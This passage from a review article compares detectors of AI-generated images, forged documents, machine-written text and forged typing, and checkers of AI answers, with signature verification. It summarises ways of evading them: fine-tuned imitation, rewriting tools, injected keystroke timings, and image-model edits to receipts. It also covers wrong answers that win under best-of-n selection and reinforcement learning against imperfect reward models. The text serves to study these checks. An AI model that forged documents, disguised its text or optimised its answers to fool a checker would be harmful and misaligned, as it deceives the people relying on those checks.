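Under the split between hardness and difference that Müller and colleagues used for speech, difference explains most of the increase in missed fakes here. When detectors trained on Nano Banana figures were tested on GPT figures, the average share of missed fakes rose by 34.6 points. Difference accounts for 38.8 points and hardness for −4.2, because GPT figures were slightly easier to catch after training on them. In the other direction, difference accounts for 57.2 of the 61.4 points. Both generators drew the same kind of picture, so the subject matter is unlikely to explain the failures. The detectors had learned cues specific to one generator, and training on both generators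 helped.

### The cues in the pixels

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, offer a more detailed view of what such cues are. Their detector, MAFDNet, looks at each image through several fixed filters that suppress the subject and bring out small irregularities. One filter shrinks the image to half size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result:

residual = image − enlarged(shrunk(image))

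One filter leaves only the fine detail that resizing destroys, where neighbouring pixels may be related differently in generated images than in photographs. Other filters bring out fine texture, abrupt changes in brightness and differences between the colour channels. A separate branch measures how the image's energy is spread across frequencies, from broad shapes to fine grain.

Ding and colleagues retrained MAFDNet with one component missing at a time. Removing any one group of filters lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to between 81.2% and 83.3%, and the filter for changes in brightness mattered most. With the frequency branch alone, accuracy was 70.6%. MAFDNet therefore relies on many weak traces, none of which shows whether the scene makes sense.

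Such traces may not survive a change in how people use a generator. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) reports that some models leave clear frequency patterns when they generate an image from scratch, but that these patterns shrink substantially when the models start from an existing image.

### Older detectors on the generators of 2025 and 2026

Ding and colleagues built AIGI-26, a collection of 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and an equal number of real images. They tested 15 published detectors on it without modifying them. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the detectors classified nearly every image as real.

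Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest and on DailyBench, a separate 2026 collection. The table gives results for four of these detectors and for MAFDNet.

| Detector | FAR as released | FAR retrained | FRR retrained | FAR on DailyBench | FRR on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 90.6% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 51.2% |
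| AIDE (2025) | 99.9% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 79.3% |
| SAFE (2025) | 99.8% | 43.8% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 62.2% |
| LTD (2026) | 96.3% | 2.2% | 23.6% | 6.0% | 90.1% |
| MAFDNet (2026) | – | 12.7% | 10.3% | 34.7% | 25.7% |

Retraining corrected most of the failures of CNND, AIDE and LTD, so most of the images they had missed contained detectable flaws that they hadn't learned to recognize. SAFE barely improved, possibly because the traces it was designed to find are too faint in these images. If so, more training examples wouldn't help.

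On DailyBench, LTD caught 94% of the fakes but also flagged 90% of the real images. The real images in its training data came from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection, and it apparently misclassified other kinds of real images as fake. A bank's signature verifier is less prone to this error because it compares each signature with reference samples from the same customer.

CNND, a plain design from 2020, was more accurate on DailyBench after retraining than any of the newer detectors except MAFDNet. Training data seems to matter at least as much as a detector's design.

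The near-chance results for the released detectors probably exaggerate the effect of new generators, because Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG to stop detectors from using file formats as a shortcut. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that light JPEG compression alone brings many detectors down to nearly 50%.

Some detectors do work on images from new generators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that existing detectors got worse on images from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, but *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a detector with 95.77% accuracy on GPT-Image-2 images.

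### Easy fakes and hard ones

Results from Gushchin and colleagues suggest that buyers can't rely on established tests to predict a detector's error on new fakes. Across 11 of the ready-made detectors they tested, AUC on GenImage had a correlation of only about 0.2 with AUC on their Expert set, which matches real and generated images closely in content and quality. The link was much closer among the online signature networks that Singhal and Sundaram trained, though those networks shared their training data.

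Training on new fakes can also make a detector worse on old ones. Gushchin and colleagues retrained the detectors on 1.1 million images. The table shows the AUC before and after retraining for four detectors that had done well on GenImage.

| Detector | GenImage | WildFake | REALIS Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.97 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.85 |
| SAFE | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.63 |
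| SPAI | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.74 → 0.83 |
| UFD | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.81 → 0.55 | 0.44 → 0.82 |

This fits the prediction that a verifier trained on hard fakes can miss easy ones, although the collections differ in their real images as well as their fakes. SPAI's AUC of 0.30 on WildFake means it tended to rate real images as more suspicious than fakes, as some voice detectors did after training on OZSpeech clones. However, two detectors that had done badly on GenImage improved there after retraining.

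### Fakes collected in the wild

Researchers who generate their own test images choose the models, the prompts and the file format, which makes the images easier to detect than those found online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead uses fakes that circulated on social media or that people submitted to a detection platform during 2024. The dataset includes 1,975 images, along with video and audio. Across all three media, it covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

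Leading open-source image detectors had an AUC 45% lower on this set than on earlier tests, a drop that would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors fine-tuned on the new data did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

Some of the low early accuracies resulted from poor training. The first report gave accuracies of 61% to 69% for three fine-tuned open models and 82% for the best commercial one. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully tuned the training settings of one of the three open models, a simple classifier on top of a pretrained vision network, and raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%.

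These fakes are now two years old. People who submit an image to a detection service already suspect it, so the set may be missing the most convincing fakes.

### Compression and resizing

Images lose fine detail when people share them online. JPEG compression discards some of it to save space, and resizing replaces each pixel with a blend of its neighbours. Both operations damage the small traces that MAFDNet and similar detectors use, and add their own traces to both real and fake images.

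Gushchin and colleagues applied a random chain of one to five kinds of processing to each image, including compression, blur, noise and colour changes. On the processed version of the Expert set, no conventional ready-made detector had an AUC above 0.550. Retrained detectors did better, but their AUCs still fell substantially. RINE fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while UFD, which had the best result on the processed set, fell only from 0.82 to 0.75.

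Repeated JPEG compression mainly made detectors miss fakes, even at the mildest setting. Compression by neural networks, a newer method, mainly made them flag real images as fake, perhaps because a neural codec redraws fine detail much as a generator does.

Detectors also missed more fakes among the highest-resolution images. Most detectors take inputs of only 224 or 256 pixels per side, so they have to shrink a large image or ignore most of it, which may explain the misses.

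A detector's ranking on clean images is a fair guide to its ranking on processed ones. Across all the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues tested, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. The exceptions matter to a buyer, though, because the best detector on clean images scored well below UFD on processed ones.

### More generators and pretrained features

Training on more generators helped the image detectors that Park and Owens tested, but *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) reports that adding more GANs to the training data made its baseline detector better at recognising other GANs and much worse at recognising diffusion models. Additional generators from one family may teach a detector little beyond that family's flaws. Variety across families should help more, but even after training on all 26 generators in AIGI-26, MAFDNet was only 65.6% to 81.6% accurate on nine unfamiliar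 generators for which Ding and colleagues give separate results.

Pretrained features help in some conditions. UFD, which held up best after processing, keeps a network already trained on a huge collection of ordinary images and adds a simple classifier. Castaneda and colleagues used the same approach. But in tests by Ding and colleagues, a detector of this type flagged 86% of DailyBench's real images as fake after retraining. PPM-CLIP, which also uses pretrained features, ranked images better than any other detector on the Treasure-37 collection, yet flagged 58.5% of the real ones at its default threshold. Pretraining therefore seems to preserve the ranking better than the threshold. A company could reset the threshold using its own real images, if they resemble the ones it will receive.

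### Can image models forge an identity document?

Two groups of researchers seem to disagree about how well AI can forge documents. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) concludes that generative models can't yet produce forgeries that match real documents under expert examination. But in AIForge-Doc v2, a test from April 2026, people could not tell documents forged with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 from real ones.

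Vinogradov tested publicly available models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, on four tasks: generating whole documents, placing a clean template in a realistic photograph, replacing portraits and adding text. Vinogradov then inspected the results for signs a document examiner would look for. The models reproduced layouts and colours well, but they smoothed away security patterns, distorted tiny lettering and gave engraved or inkjet portraits a uniform digital grain.

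The study has no detector scores or error rates, so it can't show how many of these images would pass an automated check. Vinogradov also warns that blur, compression or poor light can hide the flaws, and that some verification services check little beyond general appearance. A customer's phone photo of a passport may be too poor to show the flaws.

AIForge-Doc v2 consists of more than 3,000 forged receipts and business forms with altered totals, dates and transaction numbers. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time. TruFor, a general detector of edited images, scored 0.599, and DocTamper, which specialises in documents, scored 0.585. If those scores are AUCs, as they were in the first version of the test, TruFor would rate the forgery as more suspicious than the real document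 in only about 60% of pairs. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine.

The first version, described in *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shows why such forgeries are hard to detect. Software cut out one number with its surroundings, used an image model to change the number in the same font, and pasted only the altered field back. The edit typically covered 0.92% of the image, and the rest was genuine. TruFor had an AUC of 0.751 on these forgeries and DocTamper had 0.563, although DocTamper's developers had reported 0.98 on the conventional edits it was trained to find.

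TruFor's lower score in the second version suggests that forgeries are improving, but the choice of generator can affect the score more. In the first version, TruFor's AUC was 0.778 on edits by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.521 on edits by Ideogram, though with only 85 Ideogram images, the true value for Ideogram could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60.

The type of document probably explains most of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is the original Nano Banana, so the same model could convincingly change a number on a receipt but failed to reproduce a security pattern. A receipt has no hologram or microprinting to reproduce. The tests also differed. Vinogradov magnified details and knew what to look for, while the AIForge-Doc tests measured whether people or software could spot a small edit.

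The success of a forgery also depends on the quality of the image model. Wu and colleagues rejected five of the seven models they considered. None of 320 attempts with four of those five, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-Image-1, produced an acceptable edit. GPT-Image-2 has since produced acceptable edits of receipts, but the results don't show whether it can also imitate the security features that the models in Vinogradov's study failed to imitate.

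Neither AIForge-Doc result shows that these forgeries are undetectable in principle. Wu and colleagues set aside 3,249 forged images for training future detectors but tested only existing detectors, so the forgeries may still contain flaws that TruFor and DocTamper had never learned to find.

### Documents are harder than photographs

Fu and colleagues measured how much harder it is to detect AI-generated images of documents than of other subjects, using the same generators and detectors for both. They had image models recreate each of 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 photographs of other subjects. The average AUC of six detectors was 0.70 on documents and 0.77 on other subjects. With thresholds that accepted 95% of real images, the best detector caught 59.4% of the fake documents and 72.7% of the fake images of other subjects.

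Much of a document is blank paper, which carries few traces of generation. One detector caught 42.7% of fakes when it examined regions without text and 53.2% when it examined regions with a moderate amount of text. Many detectors examine only the centre of the page, so they may miss the most useful part. Training on documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A forger can also avoid generated pixels. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents rewrite the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The agents edited the text of the PDF files directly and kept the original fonts and layout, so a detector of generated images would have no generated pixels to detect.

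Three experienced loan reviewers, who didn't know about the forgeries, gave 132 judgements on the altered files. Only 14 raised a concern that the edits had caused, and all 14 were based on account or taxpayer numbers that disagreed, not on visual flaws. The reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 without a contradiction. Three reviewers are too few to estimate how the profession would do, and the study included no unaltered files, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

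Ren and colleagues recommend testing consistency checks and confirmation from an independent source alongside human review. A lender that gets a copy of a statement directly from the bank would have something close to a reference sample.

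## Detectors of machine-written text and forged typing

Unlike a lender, who can check a bank statement with the bank, a teacher who doubts an essay often has nothing to check it against. The wording may show signs of a language model. If the student wrote in software that logs keystrokes, the typing rhythm may also show how the text was produced.

A machine-text detector judges whether a language model wrote a text and, like an image detector, has no reference sample. An authorship verifier compares the text with a particular person's known writing to judge whether that person wrote it, so it is more like a signature verifier.

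Jabarian and Imas (2025) point out in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that buyers of detectors want few false alarms (human texts flagged as machine-written) as well as few misses, so a detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

### Trained classifiers and likelihood tests

To build a trained classifier, developers take a network already trained on ordinary text and train it further on labelled human and machine writing. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five such networks using two collections of answers to questions, one written by people and ChatGPT and the other by people and Mistral-7B, an open model. They matched the answers for length because machine answers tend to be longer, and a classifier could otherwise succeed by counting words. Each network had an AUC of at least 0.994 on the collection it was trained on and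 did worse on the other.

A likelihood test needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity tests flag text as machine-written if its perplexity is below a threshold. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the words higher probabilities. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the same as three words with probabilities of 1/4 each. Generators favour probable words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. The perplexity tests that Baidya and colleagues tried had an AUC of about 0.91.

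A likelihood test resembles a one-class model, but it models the forger instead of the genuine writer. Any text to which a language model assigns a low enough probability will pass as human-written, even if a machine wrote it.

### Detection rates since RAID

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on a collection of more than 6 million machine-written texts. The collection spans 11 models, 8 subject areas, 4 ways for a model to choose its words and 11 kinds of editing meant to fool detectors. Such editing, unfamiliar models and changes in how a model chose its words all easily fooled the detectors.

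A later competition used the same collection but let entrants train their detectors on every model and subject in it. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, report that several entries caught over 99% of machine texts with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Classifiers can evidently handle varied machine text if their training covers it. At that false-alarm rate, a school that checked 200 human-written essays would wrongly flag about ten.

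Detectors can now do much better than that on text from current models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports 98% accuracy for Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and 98% to 99% for the general-purpose models GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The general-purpose models had false-alarm rates near zero on 9,687 English documents that people had certainly written. They flagged recent documents more often, but a language model may have written some of those.

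### Imitations and rewritten text

These results are for text that wasn't meant to imitate any particular writer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. In one condition, they gave the model instructions and a few samples. In the other, they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors, at a median cost of $81 per author.

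*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran the same two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on scientific abstracts that software had rewritten to sound more human. The table shows both studies.

| Machine text | Human texts flagged | Caught by Pangram | Caught by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author imitated from a prompt | 0% | 97% | 91% |
| Author imitated after fine-tuning | 0% | 3% | 0% |
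| Rewritten abstracts | 0% (abstracts from 2013–15) | under 4% | under 4% |

Fine-tuning made the imitations better as well as harder to detect. Readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human writers' imitations to the prompted ones, but the fitted model estimates a 74% chance that they would choose the fine-tuned version as closer to the author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed features typical of machine-written text, such as clichés. They didn't test a model fine-tuned on a different author, so it's unclear whether the detectors failed because the text had become more like the author's or merely because it no longer had those features.

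Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that a language model had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. A researcher who used a model to tidy her own abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had a model write the abstract and then disguised it.

Likelihood tests also do poorly on rewritten text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) set detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate on Chinese text, and a simple likelihood test was right about 52.5% of the time on machine-rewritten text. If half the texts were human-written, it detected only about 6% of the machine-rewritten ones.

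These tests can fail in a stranger way on imitations. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests seven training-free detectors on ordinary machine text, on blog posts imitated from a few examples, and on passages from models trained further on the work of one of seven literary authors, such as Austen or Dickens. It reports AUCs, which are not tied to a fixed false-alarm rate, averaged over the generators of each kind of text.

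| Detector | Ordinary text | Blogs, imitated from examples | Literature, imitated after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Lastde++ | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Entropy | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

An AUC of 0.20 means that Fast-DetectGPT usually rated the real Dickens as more machine-like than the imitation. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to diversity: these detectors rely on human text being more varied, but the imitations were more varied and less coherent than the originals. Another possible cause is that the language model behind the test was trained on the novels, which are old and freely available, and so could predict their text unusually well. That explanation wouldn't apply to a private person's emails.

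### Comparing a text with the author's own writing

An authorship verifier has reference samples, which seem to help a great deal against prompted imitations. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted and voted on several versions. Six verifiers rejected most of the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one.

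Some of the verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. LUAR, a network that turns writing style into a list of numbers, rejected imitated emails at a rate 69% higher, in relative terms, than genuine emails by other people. With signatures, by contrast, imitation usually helps the forger. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the people it imitated, who often repeated favourite phrases. LUAR may therefore have been detecting machine text as well as checking the author.

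Newer models have done little better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They used LUAR with a threshold chosen to separate reviews by the same person from reviews by different people.

| Model | Accepted as the author |
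|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro copied sentences from the samples. Its reviews contained about 700 exact sentence matches with them for each type of prompt, even when the prompt forbade copying, while the reviewers' own texts shared only 58 with each other. The handwriting program from 2006 also succeeded by reusing pieces of the target's real writing.

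Gupta and Ishihara don't report how often their threshold accepts a review by a different person. Their average distances and spread suggest a rate of roughly 7%, if the distances are normally distributed. The threshold would then have accepted five of the six models less often than a different person who wasn't imitating anyone.

### Which of these forgeries are skilled?

If forgeries are classified by what the forger knew, plain model output counts as a random forgery, because the model was not imitating a particular author. It differs from a random signature forgery, whose only flaw is that it belongs to the wrong person, because it has other flaws that detectors are trained to recognize.

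A prompted imitation counts as a skilled forgery by the same test, since the model has seen the author's writing, but its results are weaker than that label suggests. A fine-tuned model is more like a forger who has studied and practised, and fine-tuning made detectors fail much as practised forgers make a signature verifier fail. But no study covered here tested fine-tuned imitations against an authorship verifier, where the parallel would matter most.

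Someone who rewrites machine text to avoid detection is disguising it rather than imitating an author. They need to know what gives machine text away, but nothing about any author, so the rewritten text is neither a random forgery nor a skilled one. If they adjust the rewriting using a detector's responses, the result is an optimised forgery.

### What a typing check measures

Some developers have turned from the words to the typing, on the theory that a person who composes a text pauses, hurries and hesitates in ways that pasted text doesn't. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, attacked checks of this kind. The main measurement is

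δ = standard deviation of the intervals between keystrokes / average interval

so a steady rhythm gives a low δ and an irregular one a high δ. Six other features include the share of pauses over half a second and the length of fast bursts.

The genuine samples were 13,000 typing sessions by 1,060 people, with an average δ of 0.99. The fakes were 5,000 simulated sessions of crude automated typing, with an average δ of 0.15. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups without error. Condrey says the simulated intervals were spread evenly between 30 and 80 milliseconds, but that would give a δ of about 0.26, so the simulation can't have worked quite as described. Both 0.15 and 0.26 are far below the human average.

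The forger in the main experiments has a machine-written text and a program that supplies keystroke times. He must be able to feed false keystrokes into the software, which makes this an injection attack, but he doesn't need to know how the verifier works or how the person he claims to be types. Public statistics on how people type are enough. One program produced 1,000 sessions by drawing intervals at random from human data, another produced 500 by matching human averages and spread, and a third produced 500 with a neural network trained on 5,000 human sessions.

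Every forged session passed the threshold. Five classifiers using all seven features accepted at least 99.8% of the forgeries. A stricter threshold rejects more forgeries, but it also rejects more genuine sessions.

| Threshold for δ | Neural network accepted (FAR) | Matched averages accepted (FAR) | Random draws accepted (FAR) | Human sessions rejected (FRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
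| 0.50 | 93.8% | 82.8% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 74.0% | 8.0% | 51.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.90 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.6% |

The verifiers had learned only from crude fakes, like the shape rule in the two-feature example, and Condrey never retrained them on the forgeries. Retraining would probably have helped. The neural network's forged sessions differed from human ones by 1.9 standard deviations in pause frequency. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that feature alone would give an equal error rate (EER) of about 17%, whereas a threshold on δ that rejects 16% of people still accepts 59% of these forgeries. Condrey argues that a forger could then correct such flaws. That is plausible, but the 99.8% figure doesn't measure it.

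### A hand that types and a mind that composes

A student can defeat the check without a program that forges typing by reading a machine-written essay off another screen and typing it herself, which produces a human rhythm. Condrey tested 34 sessions from an existing dataset in which people had done this, and all 34 passed, with an average δ of 0.99.

A check for forged typing can show that a person typed the text and, with reference samples, might also show who. Neither result shows that the typist composed the words. Signature verification only has to establish who signed, because a customer who signs a contract that her lawyer drafted has still signed it.

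Condrey offers a proof that timing can't reveal copying, but the proof assumes that a person types the same characters with the same timing whether composing or copying, which is nearly what it sets out to prove. Condrey accepts that the assumption is only approximate and relies on the measured gap in δ between copied and composed essays. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations, so small that the best threshold would be wrong about 47% of the time.

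That figure covers only δ. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) mentions earlier work that reliably distinguished copying from drafting by keystroke patterns. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) distinguished independent writing from AI-assisted writing with 75% to 86% accuracy, using a neural network that Condrey's experiments didn't include.

Two months later, Condrey (2026) was more hopeful in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*. People who are composing pause longer before difficult words. The correlation between a word's difficulty and the pause before it was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A classifier that included an approximation of this measure had an AUC of 0.83 against copied text and forged timing, on data from 4,971 writers. However, its two most useful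 features were ordinary timing statistics, so the result doesn't show that its performance came from the link between pauses and word difficulty. Condrey also didn't test a forger who tried to reproduce that link.

### Why a pen's rhythm protects better than a keyboard's

A forger has to reproduce one person's rhythm to fool an online signature verifier, but the typing check that Condrey attacked accepts any human rhythm. A person retyping machine-written text therefore doesn't need to imitate anyone, and a program can aim for an average human rhythm.

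A check on who is typing would be a fairer comparison with signature verification. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* describes one that works like a writer-independent signature verifier but compares the keystroke features of two essays. It should stop a stranger, and it would be harder to fool with a program that knows only public averages. It would not catch a student who types out copied text herself. Condrey's January paper lists success rates of roughly 20% to 60% for earlier attacks on identity checks. However, the March paper gives at least 80% for one of these attacks, which the January paper puts at 20% to 40%, so these rates are a poor basis for comparison.

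### Forgery type or detector design?

If the signature comparison is useful here, the type of forgery should predict a detector's error better than the detector's design does. The results from Gao and colleagues, which cover seven detectors and 11 generators, allow a rough test. The three kinds of text account for 30% of the variance in AUC and the choice of detector for 13%. Without the entropy test, which mostly ranks texts the wrong way round, the figures are 50% and 3%. But the remaining six detectors all use word probabilities in some way, so their designs don't differ much.

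*WaveDetect* (2026) provides a counterexample, comparing four more varied detectors on text from GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In its results, the choice of detector accounts for 58% of the variance in average AUC and the choice of generator for only 18%. Binoculars, a likelihood test, scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on all four generators, while RoBERTa, a trained classifier, ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. A new generator does not necessarily produce a new type of forgery, so a detector that relies on something common to all four generators can do well on each.

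Condrey's five classifiers had quite different designs, but all were trained on the same crude fakes, and all five failed. The authorship verifiers differed even on the same imitations. STAR firmly rejected them, while AdHominem was close to undecided. The type of forgery seems to predict failure better than the detector's design does when the type changes sharply and the detectors share a cue or a training set. When the forgeries are all of one type, a buyer has more reason to care about the design.

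## Checkers of AI answers under optimisation

An answer checker judges whether an answer is right, unlike a machine-text detector, which judges where a text came from. Every wrong answer therefore counts as a forgery, whoever wrote it. Developers mostly use answer checkers on language models, either to select among a model's answers or to train the model on the checker's scores. An answer checker therefore faces optimised forgeries in ordinary use, whereas a signature verifier faces them only when somebody attacks it.

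### Training and using a checker

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early checker for school mathematics. They trained a language model, the generator, to write worked solutions to about 7,500 problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, and trained a second language model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the training data included a few forgeries labelled as genuine.

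A reward model is an answer checker that scores quality, often after learning to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

There are two main ways to use a checker. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n candidate answers and the one with the highest score becomes the final answer. In reinforcement learning, the checker's scores are the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common method compares each answer with others to the same question:

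push = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the checker accepts two answers out of eight and scores them 1 and the rest 0, the accepted answers each get a push of +1.73 and the others −0.58. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that this method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

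An answer to a different question corresponds to a random forgery. A plausible but wrong answer to the right question corresponds to a skilled forgery, and an answer shaped by the checker's scores corresponds to an optimised forgery.

Signature verifiers usually train on random forgeries and later have to detect skilled ones. Many answer checkers instead train on the equivalent of skilled forgeries. For example, the wrong solutions that Cobbe and colleagues used were all attempts at the right problem. If a verifier trained on skilled forgeries can miss random ones, such a checker might accept an answer to a different question.

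*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much checkers use the question. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model's average accuracy was 64.4% with one solution per problem and 66.5% when a checker chose the best of 16. When the checker saw the solutions without the question, accuracy was still 66.1%.

That checker could evidently choose well by judging whether a solution was coherent. It still used the question to some extent, because pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed its scores more than removing the question did. But Xu and colleagues measured the size of these changes, not how often a mismatched answer would pass, so their results don't give a false acceptance rate (FAR) for random forgeries.

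The evidence on plausible wrong answers is better. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions without an answer key. The checkers were much worse at rejecting wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from this study in which the false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator got stronger. Harder problems probably don't explain the rise, because difficulty had no consistent effect on how often checkers rejected wrong answers.

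A model's plausible wrong answers fool checkers much as skilled forgeries fool signature verifiers. A skilled forgery is convincing because the forger has seen the signature he copies. The model usually hasn't seen the right answer, but its wrong answer is plausible because much of its reasoning is sound.

The comparison fits optimised forgeries best, but a forged signature is still forged however good it gets, while a model that optimises its answers against a checker may start getting them right. Developers train models against checkers for that reason, and it often works, at least for a while.

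### Choosing the best of many

Cobbe and colleagues found that using a checker to choose the best of 100 solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy kept improving up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggest that a wider search eventually does more harm than good because it finds wrong solutions that fool the checker.

A checker can have low error rates even though most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers to a hard question, and 10 are right. If the checker accepts each right answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.05, it accepts 9 right answers and 49.5 wrong ones on average, so only about 15% of the accepted answers are right.

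| Candidates that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 49.95 | 2% |

The checker's error rates are the same in every row. Writing more candidates doesn't change the percentages, because the numbers of right and wrong answers grow in proportion. When only 1% of candidates are right, the FAR would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the accepted answers to be right.

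A bank is in a much easier position because most of the signatures it receives are genuine. The organisers of the voice challenge assumed that 94% of callers were genuine. If the same share of samples were genuine and the error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of accepted samples would be genuine.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in real data. It sorts questions by how many attempts a model needed before the checker accepted an answer. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers and found that errors were more common on questions that had needed more attempts. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated the problem.

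Continuing to search is especially unwise when mistakes do a lot of harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates the best number of attempts for several models whose programs had to pass imperfect tests. When a wrong program was assumed to do ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number for almost every model was zero.

### Why the highest score may belong to a wrong answer

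In the example above, the checker only accepts or rejects. Best-of-n selection uses the highest score, so the most extreme scores matter more than the average ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out what happens when the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. The highest of n scores from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

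μ + σ√(2 ln n)

Right answers usually have the higher mean, which matters most when n is small. If the scores of wrong answers vary more, their highest score grows faster and eventually overtakes. This happens at about

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose right answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right answer at about 3,000 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.6, this happens at about 260. These estimates come from a rough formula that ignores how rare right answers are. The rarer they are, the sooner wrong answers catch up.

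Yano and colleagues tested the idea with several reward models on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased, which Cobbe and colleagues had also found.

They also devised a rule for stopping the search early. Software fits two bell curves to the scores so far, treats the higher-scoring one as the right answers, and stops when more candidates seem likely to lower accuracy. The rule can be used without knowing which answers are right. For one reward model, it improved accuracy on the datasets where too much searching had reduced it. The rule would fail if wrong answers scored higher on average, because the software would then treat them as the right ones.

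### True and measured reward

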